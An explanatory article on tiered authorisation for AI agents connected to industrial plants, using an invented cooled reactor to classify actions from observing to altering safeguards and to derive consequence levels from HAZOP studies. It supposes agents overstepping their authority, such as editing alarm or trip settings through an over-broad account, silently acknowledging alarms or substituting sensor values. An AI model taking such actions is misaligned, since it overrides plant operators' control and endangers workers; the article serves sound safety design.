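# Risk-tiered authorisation for AI agents that control physical processes

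## Industrial processes, their controls and the agents connected to them

An AI agent chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Most agents work on code, documents and web pages, but some can reach physical equipment such as pumps, furnaces, building heating or excavators. Such an agent might only read a thermometer, or it might switch off the device that shuts a reactor down in an emergency. Risk-tiered authorisation sorts an agent's possible actions by the kind of change they make and the harm that could follow, and requires stronger permission for the more dangerous ones. Much of the thinking behind it comes from the operators of chemical plants, refineries and power stations, who had to settle who may change what long before language models existed.

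### Control loops and the people who supervise them

Industrial plants rely mainly on control loops to stay steady. In each loop, a sensor measures some quantity, and a controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or a motor's speed to reduce the difference. With a room thermostat, for example, someone chooses a setpoint of 20 °C, and the heating runs until the thermometer reads 20 °C.

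Industrial controllers usually do more than switch on and off. A common kind, the proportional-integral or PI controller, computes its output as

u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫ e(t) dt

where e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, and engineers choose the constants K_p and K_i to suit the equipment. The first term responds to the present gap. The second adds up past gaps, so a small error that persists goes on moving the valve until the error disappears. Nothing in the formula tests whether the setpoint is a sensible one. If someone types in a bad target, the controller drives the plant there, and does so accurately.

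Operators are responsible for choosing good targets. They watch the plant from a control room, change setpoints, start and stop equipment, and step in when something breaks. Responding to faults is the hardest part of the job. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators have to interpret alarms, written procedures, piping diagrams, trends and interlocks (automatic rules that block unsafe combinations of equipment states), then work out how to reach a safe mode of operation without causing a shutdown.

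Operators have to intervene most often when they have the least attention to spare. Colin Hams of the automation company Honeywell told a 2026 users' conference that an operator can supervise hundreds of variables in steady operation but can actively follow only three to five during a start-up or an upset, when manual interventions can climb from a few an hour to hundreds. These figures, reported in Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), deserve some caution because Hams was presenting a product meant to ease operators' workload. Still, the pattern explains why companies want agents in control rooms.

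### An example reactor and its safeguards

From here on, the example is an invented plant with one cooled reactor, in which a reaction gives off heat. One control loop holds the reactor at 80 °C by adjusting the coolant flow, and another holds the raw material feed at its own setpoint. A high alarm sounds at 88 °C, a trip acts at 95 °C, and the reaction runs away above 110 °C.

Runaway happens because the two sides of the heat balance grow at different speeds. As a rule of thumb, a reaction's heat output doubles with every 10 °C. The heat that a cooling system can remove rises only in proportion to the difference between the reactor's temperature and the coolant's. Suppose that the reaction gives off 100 kW at 80 °C, that the coolant enters at 20 °C, and that cooling at full strength removes 8.9 kW for each degree of difference. Ignoring the raw material that the reaction uses up, the balance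 looks like this:

| Reactor temperature | Heat from the reaction | Most that cooling can remove | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 100 kW | 533 kW | Setpoint |
| 88 °C | 174 kW | 604 kW | High alarm |
| 95 °C | 283 kW | 667 kW | Trip |
| 110 °C | 800 kW | 800 kW | Balance point |
| 120 °C | 1,600 kW | 889 kW | Runaway |

Full cooling can always bring the temperature back down while it is below 110 °C. Above that, the reaction produces heat faster than full cooling can remove it, and the difference grows with each extra degree.

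Time matters as much as temperature. If the reactor holds about five tonnes of an organic liquid, which needs 10,000 kJ to warm by one degree, and the cooling fails completely at 80 °C, the alarm sounds after about ten minutes. The temperature reaches the trip point about five minutes later and would reach 110 °C about five and a half minutes after that.

A safeguard is any device, system or procedure that stops a deviation from becoming an accident, and plants arrange several in succession. The first is an alarm, which alerts an operator but changes nothing in the plant. In this example, the operator has about five minutes to find the cause and restore the cooling before the next safeguard acts.

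The next safeguard is the trip, an automatic shutdown by a safety system that is separate from the ordinary controls. Here it stops the feed and opens an emergency cooling supply without waiting for human approval. Its separateness matters more than its speed. If the controller's thermometer sticks at 80 °C while the reactor heats up, the controller has no error to correct, and an alarm that relies on the same thermometer stays silent. The trip's own thermometer reads 95 °C and triggers the shutdown.

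The relief valve comes last. It is a mechanical valve that opens when the pressure in the vessel passes a fixed value, and it needs no software or electricity. It keeps the vessel from bursting by letting some of the contents out, which may be a hazard in itself, and it does not stop the reaction.

Real plants have many of each of these parts. The simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* (2026), an open-source framework for testing language-model agents on process faults, has eight PI control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety instrumented functions (the industry's name for trips of this kind).

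Engineers also set safe operating limits, which are bounds on temperature, pressure, flow and similar quantities outside which nobody may run the plant. Within these limits, an operator may change a setpoint, the current target value, for ordinary reasons such as a change of product. For example, a reactor setpoint of 78 °C is unremarkable and 84 °C may be reasonable, but 93 °C would put normal operation above the alarm and only two degrees below the trip.

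### An agent with two setpoints

A language-model agent connected to such a plant needs one channel for receiving data and another for sending commands. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a design in which software turns plant data into events with labels that a language model can interpret, and sends them to the agents. Software services then pass the agents' commands to the modules that run the equipment. A digital twin, a software model that mirrors the plant, sits between the agents and the equipment.

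The agent in the example can read every sensor and change the feed and temperature setpoints, but it cannot move any valve directly. The cooling can easily handle a small change, such as moving the temperature setpoint from 80 °C to 85 °C, which raises the heat output by about 40 per cent. But a setpoint of 92 °C makes the controller reduce the coolant flow until the reactor passes its alarm threshold. At a setpoint of 120 °C, the trip is the only remaining protection against a runaway, with the relief valve behind it.

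The danger from the feed setpoint is less obvious and arguably worse. Suppose the agent doubles the feed, and that this doubles the heat output at every temperature. The controller opens the coolant valve further, so the temperature display still reads 80 °C, but the balance point falls from 110 °C to about 98 °C, only three degrees above the trip. If the cooling then failed, the reactor would cover those three degrees in under a minute, whereas the trip previously had more than five minutes to take effect. The trip now protects much less than it did, even though the agent has not changed any safeguard.

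Agents can also save money by preventing shutdowns. In *OperAItor*, 18 fault scenarios stop the simulated plant when no agent intervenes, at a cost of $399,000 under the benchmark's assumptions. Agents running on three small language models, with each command checked before it took effect, cut the number of stops to between five and eight and recovered $209,000 to $265,000. Stopping is usually safe but expensive, so an agent's benefit comes largely from steering a faulty plant away from shutdown, which means acting when the plant is already closer than usual to its limits.

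### Ability, authority and authorisation

*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) separates an AI system's capability (how well it predicts, reasons and optimises) from its authority (what it may influence in the real world). Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, thinks capability is the wrong focus, though discussions of AI in industry tend to dwell on it. On this view, an AI system that understands how a reactor works is not necessarily dangerous, but one that can influence the reactor may be. Risk arises when capability is combined with authority, and it grows as the path from a digital decision to a physical consequence gets shorter.

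The argument rests on an old principle of process safety, that the control function should not be its own last line of protection. Even a capable controller can receive bad data, respond too slowly or make the wrong move in abnormal conditions. Process engineers therefore assume that every actor will eventually be wrong and ask whether the plant stays safe when that happens. Koelemij applies the same assumption to AI and would let it advise and optimise, provided that people can override it and the independent safeguards stay outside its reach.

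One of Koelemij's headings, "Capability Does Not Create Risk. Authority Does.", overstates the argument under it. It is more accurate to say that capability and authority create risk together, since Koelemij also accepts that advice influences action. An agent with no write access to the example reactor could still recommend 92 °C to an operator busy with forty other readings, who could then enter that value into the controller. Removing the agent's authority makes its influence on the reactor less direct but doesn't eliminate it.

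There is a second complication, which the word "authority" tends to hide. What an agent may do and what it can do are separate facts about a plant, and they drift apart easily. Suppose that the account through which the agent sends its two setpoints also happens to accept edits to alarm values. Nobody has given the agent permission to move the high alarm from 88 °C to 98 °C, but the command would work. Three terms keep this straight:

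- *Ability* is what the agent can in fact bring about, given its skill and its connections.
- *Authority* is what it is allowed to change in the plant.
- *Authorisation* is the decision, made outside the agent, that a given action may go ahead.

An agent can have authority over a temperature setpoint and still need authorisation for a particular change from 80 °C to 90 °C. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that frontier models have already operated industrial equipment, including a robotic arm, in laboratory tests.

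### What agents control in 2026

How much authority companies have given AI depends on the industry and, even more, on the kind of AI. The best survey, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), covers 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. None gave a model the highest of four levels of responsibility, an autonomous high-risk role in which it would issue safety-critical commands without human approval. Four let a model act alone in low-stakes settings. Of the 15 studies on control and optimisation, 12 took place entirely in simulation. The main exception reported energy savings of 47.9 per cent from a language model that supervised the air conditioning of a real office for about seven and a half weeks.

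Neubauer and colleagues interpret the absence of high-risk roles as restraint by researchers. That may be right, but they also note that few research groups can use a real building with the necessary instruments for months at a time, which would produce much the same gap. Their review is good evidence about the academic literature. However, it excludes preprints and vendors' demonstrations, and its largest group of models is the GPT-4 family, so it is weak evidence about what companies were selling by the end of 2026.

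Commercial building systems have moved further, at least in what the software can do. In October 2026, Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition, a platform that puts agents on top of a building's heating, cooling, security and power systems. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but the company's technology chief, Suresh Venkatarayalu, has made a commercial decision not to switch on the autonomous mode. He expects people to stay in the loop for probably two to three years, after which customers will decide (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*).

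A bad command can do more harm in chemical plants and refineries, and they have been slower to adopt agents. *Setting up for agentic AI* (2026), published in April by the process-control trade magazine Control Global, reports that the process industries are holding back and trying agents in non-critical settings. The agents that Emerson (2026) introduced in July for power and water plants analyse conditions in the background and recommend improvements, while operators stay in command.

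Honeywell's Experion Cognition, a separate product for industrial control rooms, goes beyond recommending. In June Honeywell (2026) announced that it makes "recommendations and automated decisions", and demonstrated it at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, that belongs to the plastics producer Borouge International. It is less clear what the agents may change. Honeywell did not mention setpoints in the announcement. Hams said that the system allows closed-loop action, meaning action with no person in between, such as automatically replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Hams added that the plant's own experts verify every response beforehand, so that the AI does not improvise during an upset. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), Hams's colleague Graeme Laycock instead describes a system that carries out changes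 the user has approved and that the user can pause. Both accounts can be true if each plant chooses how much to automate.

On the example reactor, replacing a sensor value with a calculated one has nearly the same effect as changing the setpoint. If the calculated value is three degrees too low, the controller will hold the reading at 80 °C and the reactor at 83 °C. An authorisation scheme that restricted setpoint changes but not sensor substitution would not prevent this.

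The Ruwais trial took place in a live production environment. In November, Borouge was still presenting it as progress toward an AI-driven control room and describing gains such as a 20 per cent cut in downtime as potential, according to WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026).

A gas plant in Saudi Arabia is a clearer case of agents that write to a running process. In October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents "directly and autonomously control" acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant, the step that uses a chemical solvent called an amine to strip corrosive gases out of raw natural gas. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and feedback, rather than language models, and Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant. Engineers tested the agents'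 reliability, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions still applied. Yokogawa reports that the process uses 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, and needs far fewer manual interventions. These are the supplier's initial results, and the detailed evaluation was still under way when it announced them.

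Fadhili shows that a company will give software authority over a hazardous process when the software has a narrow numerical task and an independent safety system backs it up. A language-model agent is less constrained, because it can read a procedure, form a plan and call any tool its account can reach. In the example reactor, it could read a temperature, recommend a new setpoint, change the setpoint itself, double the feed, substitute a sensor value or change the alarm limit. An authorisation scheme has to specify which of these actions need permission, and from whom.

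## Classes of action, from observation to altering safeguards

The simplest way to sort an agent's actions is by the kind of change they make. The scale used here has six types: observe, advise, adjust within limits, operate equipment, reconfigure controls and alter safeguards. It combines ideas from process-safety practice with the access levels tried in recent agent projects. No standards body has adopted it, and others could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

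### The six types on the example reactor

An agent *observes* when it reads data without changing the plant, for example by collecting a reactor's temperature, coolant flow and alarm history. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a plan to help the operators of a particle detector at CERN. The plan begins with a pilot in which the assistant can look up measurements and documents but cannot execute anything.

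An agent *advises* when it recommends an action that a person then carries out or rejects. If the reactor needs a little more coolant each day to stay at 80 °C, the agent might suggest that the operator have the cooling surfaces cleaned. In a later stage of the CERN plan, the assistant proposes a pre-approved procedure, such as resetting a group of circuit boards, and previews the low-level operations. This is still advice because nothing happens until an operator confirms, although that takes only one click.

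To *adjust within limits* is to change a target value inside a range that somebody else has set. The reactor agent might be allowed to move the temperature setpoint between 75 and 85 °C. A range alone is a weak limit, because an agent can jump from one end to the other or swing back and forth inside it. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent that changes setpoints on a research institute's test plant, an air-handling system like those in industrial dry rooms. The software there also limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the cumulative change, and imposes a wait between changes. A request for 93 °C on the reactor would fall outside this type, because somebody would first have to move the limit, which belongs to one of the last two types.

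The agent *operates equipment* when it starts, stops, opens or closes something, such as a standby coolant pump. A setpoint change passes through a controller that moves the valve gradually and keeps correcting it, whereas a pump is either on or off. The agents in *OperAItor* can change setpoints and the feed rate, start standby pumps, and request emergency cooling or rapid venting of hydrogen.

To *reconfigure controls* is to change how the automatic controllers work: their constants, their programs, the sensors they rely on or the range of setpoints they accept. This includes replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. If the agent halved K_p on the coolant loop, the display would still show 80 °C. The mistake would become apparent only when something disturbed the reactor and the cooling responded too weakly.

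Finally, the agent *alters safeguards* when it changes an alarm, a trip, a relief valve or a safe operating limit. Moving the reactor's trip from 95 °C to 105 °C has no effect on a normal day. If the cooling failed, though, the trip would act about 75 seconds before the reactor reached 110 °C, instead of five and a half minutes before. *OperAItor* bars its agents from the last two types of action, so they cannot retune controllers, move trip thresholds or bypass a trip.

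From adjustment onwards, the classes are ordered roughly by how few safeguards remain to catch a mistake and how long it can stay hidden. A wrong setpoint shows up on a screen within minutes, but a wrong trip value may go unnoticed for years, until the trip is needed.

### Published scales, applied to the reactor

Other scales exist, each suited to the setting it came from. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant for engineers who program PLCs (programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run industrial machinery). It has four access levels: advice in text, code displayed in the chat, compilation, and deployment to the controller. The engineer triggers compilation and must explicitly confirm deployment.

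These are steps in a programmer's work. The first three happen at a desk, and everything that can move a machine falls into the fourth, deployment. This grouping does little harm on the demonstration plant, which sorts chrome, red and black metal discs on a conveyor belt. On the reactor, a program that renames a log entry and a program that removes an interlock would both count as deployment. Kersting and Benndorf also found that they had to explain the plant's physical layout to the model, because the lists of signals and labels did not convey it, and an agent that knows only a valve's label does not know what is behind the valve.

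*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also grades access by tool, on a real machine that builds mirrors from layers a few nanometres thick. The agent's 17 tools fall into three cumulative tiers: Read, Recipe and Manual. The machine's checks stop physically invalid commands but do not model the deposition process, so the operator applies other rules from a written document, such as the maximum thickness and the need for human authorisation of a new pair of materials.

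The building review by Neubauer and colleagues comes closer to what a plant needs because its scale includes consequence. Its four roles are advice that informs a human's decision, output that a human reviews, autonomous action at low risk (such as adjusting comfort setpoints), and autonomous action at high risk (such as equipment sequencing or the emergency shutdown of a boiler). But the scale separates low from high risk only for autonomous action, so advice about a boiler shutdown falls in the same role as advice about the temperature of a meeting room. It also does not distinguish changing a controller's logic from changing its setpoint.

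The most detailed of these scales comes from finance. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose twelve classes, running from reading data through drafting, internal records and external messages to moving funds, changing access rights and creating further agents. They organise the classes by reversibility, and treat the last two as dangerous because those actions amplify what the agent can do next. This is a good insight and it carries over to plants, where altering a safeguard similarly makes every later mistake more dangerous. (Classes can be finer still: *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses 33 of them for computer commands.)

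Here is roughly where three reactor actions would fall, as nearly as the definitions allow:

| Action on the reactor | Kersting and Benndorf | Neubauer and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a setpoint of 92 °C | Advice | Advice, human decides | Recommendation, fully reversible |
| Change the setpoint from 80 °C to 81 °C unasked | No matching level | Autonomous, low or high risk | Internal record, reversible |
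| Move the trip from 95 °C to 105 °C | Deployment | Autonomous, high risk | Infrastructure change, irreversible |

The last column looks odd. A trip setting and a setpoint are both among the easiest things in the plant to restore, but restoring them doesn't undo what the reactor did in the meantime, which could include overheating. Hsu and colleagues note that experts in other fields would have to rework the details of their scheme. They record the consequences of failure on a separate axis that describes where the agent works.

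### Restoring a setpoint and restoring a batch

Reversibility has an exact meaning in software. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a way to block risky tool calls, starts from the definition in classical planning, where an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) turns this idea into three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the prior state. Whoever acted must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

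These requirements are hard to meet even on a computer. Waghmare and Sufi show that restoring a saved copy of a file can wipe out a colleague's later edits, and that deleting a new database table can destroy a row someone has added since, while leaving the database looking as it did at the start. People also disagree about what counts as reversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 software tools with an AI system's help, Sufi gave 75 the same rating as the project's own draft and rated 67 less reversible.

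Suppose the agent raises the reactor's setpoint from 80 °C to 85 °C for an hour during a batch, then puts it back. This change meets two of the three requirements, because the control system has a record of the old value and the agent can write it back unaided. It fails the other because the reaction has already acted on the changed state. The reaction runs about 1.4 times as fast at 85 °C, so in that hour it goes as far as it would in 85 minutes at 80 °C. No command can undo the extra 25 minutes of reaction. If the product spoils when it reacts for too long, the batch is ruined even though the control system shows the old setpoint fully restored.

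In a real case of this, Penkov and colleagues' agent used the calibration data it received to write a recipe that passed the machine's checks but produced a mirror whose repeating layers missed the target thickness by 20 per cent, against a tolerance of 3 per cent. With measurements of the results, the agent corrected the recipe and reduced the error to 2.26 and then 0.79 per cent. These corrections improved later mirrors but did not repair the failed one.

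Time is the other difference. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course in the middle of a task, sorts actions by whether their effects can be rolled back, and leaves elapsed time out of the calculation as a sunk cost. That is reasonable for edits to documents, but a reactor keeps changing while the agent thinks. If the agent sets 120 °C by mistake, the controller shuts off the coolant and, if the trip is also out of action, the temperature reaches 110 °C after about 21 minutes. Restoring the setpoint prevents a runaway only if it happens before then. So whether somebody can recover from a physical action depends on how much time has passed, and the time available depends on the equipment.

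### One degree on a tank and one degree on a reactor

Suppose the plant also has a tank of rinse water at 40 °C, with a heater too weak to take it past 55 °C. The agent raises the tank's setpoint by one degree, then does the same on the reactor. Both actions are adjustments within limits, and the commands would look almost identical in a log.

Repeated mistakes on the tank can heat the water to 55 °C at most, because the tank loses more heat as it warms and the heater cannot keep up. On the reactor, a one-degree increase is also harmless in itself. It raises the heat output by about 7 per cent, which the cooling can easily handle, and if the cooling then failed, the alarm would sound after about eight and a half minutes instead of ten. But thirty such steps lead to 110 °C, and from there the reaction supplies its own heat, with no physical limit like the tank's.

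The type of action therefore doesn't determine its risk. Each class also needs a consequence level, which is the severity of the worst credible outcome, assuming the safeguards fail. Plants can take this level from their hazard studies. The tank adjustment then becomes "adjust within limits, minor" and the reactor adjustment "adjust within limits, severe", so the two can require different authorisation.

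Each action needs a type as well as a consequence level. Using the level alone would be simpler, but it would not distinguish between quite different actions on the reactor that share the same worst outcome. A mistaken setpoint and a disabled trip can both end in a runaway, so they get the same level if the safeguards are assumed to fail in both cases. But the alarm and the trip are still in place after a bad setpoint, whereas disabling the trip removes part of the protection against every other mistake as well.

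The pairs of action type and consequence level also don't form a single ranking. Retuning the rinse tank's controller is a higher type of action than changing the reactor's setpoint, but it probably deserves less scrutiny. Five consequence levels would give thirty classes, many of which can share the same authorisation requirement.

### Actions that are hard to place

Reading is usually the easy case. But if an agent needs the composition of a reactor's contents, a person or machine has to open a sampling valve and draw off hot liquid, so the action counts as operating equipment even though its purpose is to get information.

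Some purely electronic readings also have physical effects. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) reported that a ping sweep, which sends a short query to every address on a network to find connected devices, made a nine-foot robotic arm swing about 180 degrees while its controller was supposedly on standby. Another sweep froze a control system in a chip factory and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers.

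Helms, Salazar and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Active Scanning for Energy Delivery Systems*, found that most papers warning about active scanning cite the Sandia report, and that the incidents date from 1998 to 2004. They then scanned 38 devices in three test facilities, sometimes aggressively. Only one device had problems, which a reboot fixed, and they concluded that scanning is unlikely to harm energy systems. One in 38 is reassuring for an office network, but less so for a plant with several hundred devices, some of them older than those tested. A sensible rule is to class reading values that the plant already publishes as observation, and to class probing controllers directly as an action on them, according to what they control.

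Advice raises a different problem, because its class depends on what people do with it. If the operators have entered every recommended setpoint unchanged for six months, the agent is in effect adjusting the reactor. Hsu and colleagues assign a deployment to a higher tier of autonomy when the logs show that approvals have become reflexive, whatever the software's settings. Their evidence would include how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them.

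When reviewers accept every proposal, they may be approving without checking, or the advice may simply have been good. Hsu and colleagues suggest inserting wrong proposals, which the system intercepts before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Until a plant has run a test like this, the cautious choice is to give advice the same consequence level as the action it recommends.

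Acknowledging an alarm on a person's behalf belongs in the same class as altering safeguards, even though in *OperAItor* it leaves the process unchanged and clears no interlock. An alarm protects the reactor only if a person responds to it. At 88 °C the operator has about five minutes before the trip acts, and if the agent acknowledges the alarm and the horn stops, the operator may never notice it.

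A single fault can set off several alarms at once, and a busy operator would welcome help. If the agent groups the alarms on a separate screen, it is giving advice. Changing their configured priorities is a different class of action. Koelemij lists altered alarm priorities among the small, individually plausible changes by which a compromised system could wear down a plant's margins.

Writing to a data record can be deceptive, because the edit may change the physical process. For example, a feed controller may calculate its flow from a database entry for the strength of the raw material. If an agent finds an entry of 50 per cent, decides that it is a typing error and changes it to 25, the controller doubles the feed. If the raw material really was at 50 per cent, the reactor loses most of its margin above the trip, just as it would if the agent had doubled the feed setpoint. This would be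 a minor, reversible edit on a scale made for office work, but on the reactor it is at least an adjustment. If nothing limits the value that the controller will accept, it amounts to reconfiguring the controls.

When an agent writes a value, the class of that action should depend on where equipment uses the value. Penkov and colleagues were stricter and gave their agent no access to the laboratory's calibration records. It could write only to its own project, and a person entered every measurement used to judge its work.

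Doing nothing is the hardest choice to place on this scale. In *OperAItor*, "no action" is an explicit command that the agent can choose, so the choice is at least logged. But if the coolant pump has stopped and the agent is responsible for starting the spare, doing nothing has the same result as switching the pump off. An authorisation check cannot prevent harm from a missing command, because it can only refuse commands that the agent issues.

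Slowness has the same effect as inaction. *OperAItor* pauses the simulated plant while its agents compute, so its results leave out the effects of delay. On a real reactor, that delay would include the time a command spends waiting for approval. It is probably more practical to classify the agent's duty to act than its failure to act. Where a plant relies on an agent to act, the agent's inaction takes the consequence level of the event it was meant to prevent, and a timer should pass the task to an operator or an automatic system well before the alarm.

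Stopping should not get a blanket exemption, even though shutting down is the usual response when in doubt. It is mostly safe on the example reactor, because the trip stops the feed and opens the emergency cooling. But HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, warns that when a powder drier shuts down, its insulation can hold in heat for a long time, and the leftover powder may begin to decompose.

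The reactor in *OperAItor* is another exception. Its reaction absorbs heat, and the incoming feed helps carry heat away. When the pressure first gets too high, the protective system therefore cuts the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed running. An agent that shut off everything at that point would remove some of the cooling. Even a correct stop takes time. On the deposition machine used by Penkov and colleagues, the abort command returns immediately, but the shutdown it triggers takes about 30 seconds, and an unanswered dialog box on the operator's screen can stall it.

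A stop command therefore needs a class, like any other command, based on the state in which it leaves the plant. For the example reactor, this is a reason to let the agent call the trip whenever it likes, even though some production would be lost. For the drier, somebody should first decide where the heat will go.

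## Deriving an action's class from a hazard study

Consequence levels for an agent can come from existing hazard studies. Plants that handle dangerous chemicals have usually already worked out what can go wrong in each pipe and vessel, how badly it could end and what would prevent it. Engineers call this process hazard analysis. In the United States, the federal rule in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires it and accepts several methods, from checklists to fault trees. The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is the most useful of these here because it examines a plant one quantity at a time, and most of what an agent writes to a plant is a quantity.

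### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP is a series of meetings. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, describes a team of specialists from several disciplines, a trained leader who guides the examination and, preferably, a recorder who writes down the results.

The team divides the plant into parts small enough that it can state the purpose of each one, called its design intent. In the example plant, these parts might be the feed line, the reactor and the coolant circuit. The feed line's design intent is to deliver raw material at the rate given by the feed setpoint. The team then lists the properties that describe this intent, such as flow, temperature and composition.

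For each property, the team goes through a fixed list of guide words. The basic ones are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Others, such as "early", "late", "before" and "after", cover timing and sequence. A guide word combined with a property describes a deviation from the design intent. "No flow" in the feed line could result from a closed valve, "reverse flow" means that the reactor's contents are running back towards the tank, and "as well as" applied to composition suggests water or rust in the raw material. The team skips meaningless combinations, such as "reverse temperature".

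For every plausible deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any further measures it recommends. Going through the whole list catches deviations that sound harmless, such as "less temperature" in the reactor. At 60 °C the reaction runs at a quarter of its usual rate, so unreacted raw material builds up in the vessel. If the reactor then warms to 80 °C, the built-up material reacts too, releasing more heat than the current feed alone would produce.

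### The row for "more feed"

Here is how a team might fill in one row for the example reactor:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Feed line, from the raw material tank to the reactor |
| Design intent | Deliver raw material at the feed setpoint |
| Deviation | More flow |
| Causes | Somebody enters too high a setpoint; the flow sensor reads low; the feed valve sticks open; the record of the raw material's strength is wrong |
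| Consequence A | The reaction gives off more heat, and the balance point falls (to about 98 °C at double the feed) |
| Safeguards against A | None |
| Consequence B | The coolant flow does not rise to match, the reaction runs away and the vessel may burst |
| Safeguards against B | Temperature control loop, high alarm at 88 °C, trip at 95 °C, relief valve |
| Recommendations | Add a high-flow alarm and a maximum feed setpoint |

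The two consequences are worth entering separately. In *Key Questions and Answers in Process Safety*, the consultancy Primatech advises teams to list safeguards individually, because one cause can have several consequences and a safeguard may not apply to all of them. The reactor stays at 80 °C as long as the cooling can keep up, so neither the alarm nor the trip responds to the lost margin.

The team also has to decide how much "more" is credible. If the heat output grows in proportion to the feed, the balance point falls to 95 °C, the trip setting, at about 2.4 times the normal feed. Above about 5.3 times the normal feed, full cooling cannot hold the reactor even at 80 °C. Knowing the largest flow the feed pump can deliver would therefore help the team decide.

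Consequence B can develop quickly. Suppose the feed doubles while the coolant valve stays at its normal opening, perhaps because somebody left the controller in manual mode. The reactor then reaches the alarm threshold after about nine minutes, the trip point less than four minutes later, and 110 °C after about sixteen minutes in all.

Finally, the team rates how bad the outcome could be. Companies choose their own scales, and the example plant uses five levels: negligible, minor, serious, severe (deaths on site) and catastrophic (deaths off site). A burst reactor could kill the people working near it, so the team rates this row "severe".

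### From the study to the agent's actions

In a study like this, an agent is just one more entry under "causes". Koelemij points out that the process does not respond to organisational categories, so a runaway that an operator starts and one that an AI system starts can follow the same path to the same result. The team can therefore reuse the consequences it has already worked out. The derivation goes like this:

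1. List every value and command that the agent's account can write, including those that nobody expects it to use. This list should come from the control system's permissions, because the agent's instructions only describe what it is supposed to do.
2. Trace each item to the deviations it can cause. The record of the raw material's strength, for example, leads to "more flow".
3. For each deviation, find the worst credible consequence in the study, assuming that no safeguard responds.
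4. Assign the highest of these levels to the action.
5. Repeat the exercise for startup, shutdown, maintenance and degraded conditions, and keep a separate level for each.

If the study has no row for a deviation, the action has no level yet, and the agent should not be authorised to take it until the team has examined the gap.

The word "credible" in the third step allows the team to take physical limits into account. The team may rely on the rinse tank's heater being weak, because no command can make it stronger, but not on a software cap on the tank's setpoint, which is a safeguard that somebody could edit.

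The repetition in the fifth step takes the most work, and it is easy to skip. The same command can have very different consequences depending on what the plant is doing:

| Command | Normal running | Reactor empty, maintenance crew on site |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the feed setpoint | Severe: runaway | Severe: raw material enters a vessel that may have somebody inside |
| Raise the reactor's temperature setpoint | Severe: runaway | Negligible: there is nothing to react |
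| Start the rinse pump | Minor: spilled water | Serious: a fitter may be working on the pump |
| Raise the rinse tank's setpoint | Minor: water at 55 °C | Minor: water at 55 °C |

Hazard studies often cover abnormal states poorly. IEC notes that most documented design intents describe only basic functions under normal operating conditions, and it asks teams to consider foreseeable abnormal conditions too. The US rule in eCFR requires written procedures for startup, temporary operation, emergency shutdown and other phases, which the team can use as a list of states to examine.

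Degraded equipment also matters when the level stays the same. If deposits on the cooling surfaces cut the cooling capacity by 30 per cent, doubling the feed brings the balance point down to about 92 °C, which is below the trip, compared with 98 °C in a clean reactor. Faults can also make an ordinary command useless. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a numerically valid temperature setpoint that the plant cannot reach because the cooling is already at its maximum. In *OperAItor*'s offline analysis of four scenarios with failed condenser cooling, none of the single actions evaluated would have led to a recovery.

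An agent's class table therefore has to depend on the plant's state, and something has to determine that state. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the actions that industrial language models propose, has a sensible rule that an agent's authority may narrow when evidence is poor or conditions are abnormal, but can't widen just because the model's output requests more. For the same reason, if the state is uncertain, the plant should use the action's highest class in any state that is still possible.

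### Why the safeguards do not count yet

An action is rated as though the trip and the relief valve did not exist, even though the plant has both. The US rule already requires hazard analyses to address the consequences when engineering and administrative controls fail. Two other reasons for rating actions this way apply especially to agents.

One reason not to count on the trip when rating actions is that actions can remove safeguards. If the team did count on it, raising the reactor's setpoint to 120 °C would look tolerable because the trip would stop the reaction. Moving the trip from 95 °C to 125 °C would look harmless too, because the reactor normally stays at 80 °C. An agent with permission for both could then cause a runaway through two actions with low ratings.

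The trip must also not count twice. A later calculation will credit each safeguard according to how often it fails, so if the consequence level had already been lowered because of the trip, the same device would make the action look safer twice.

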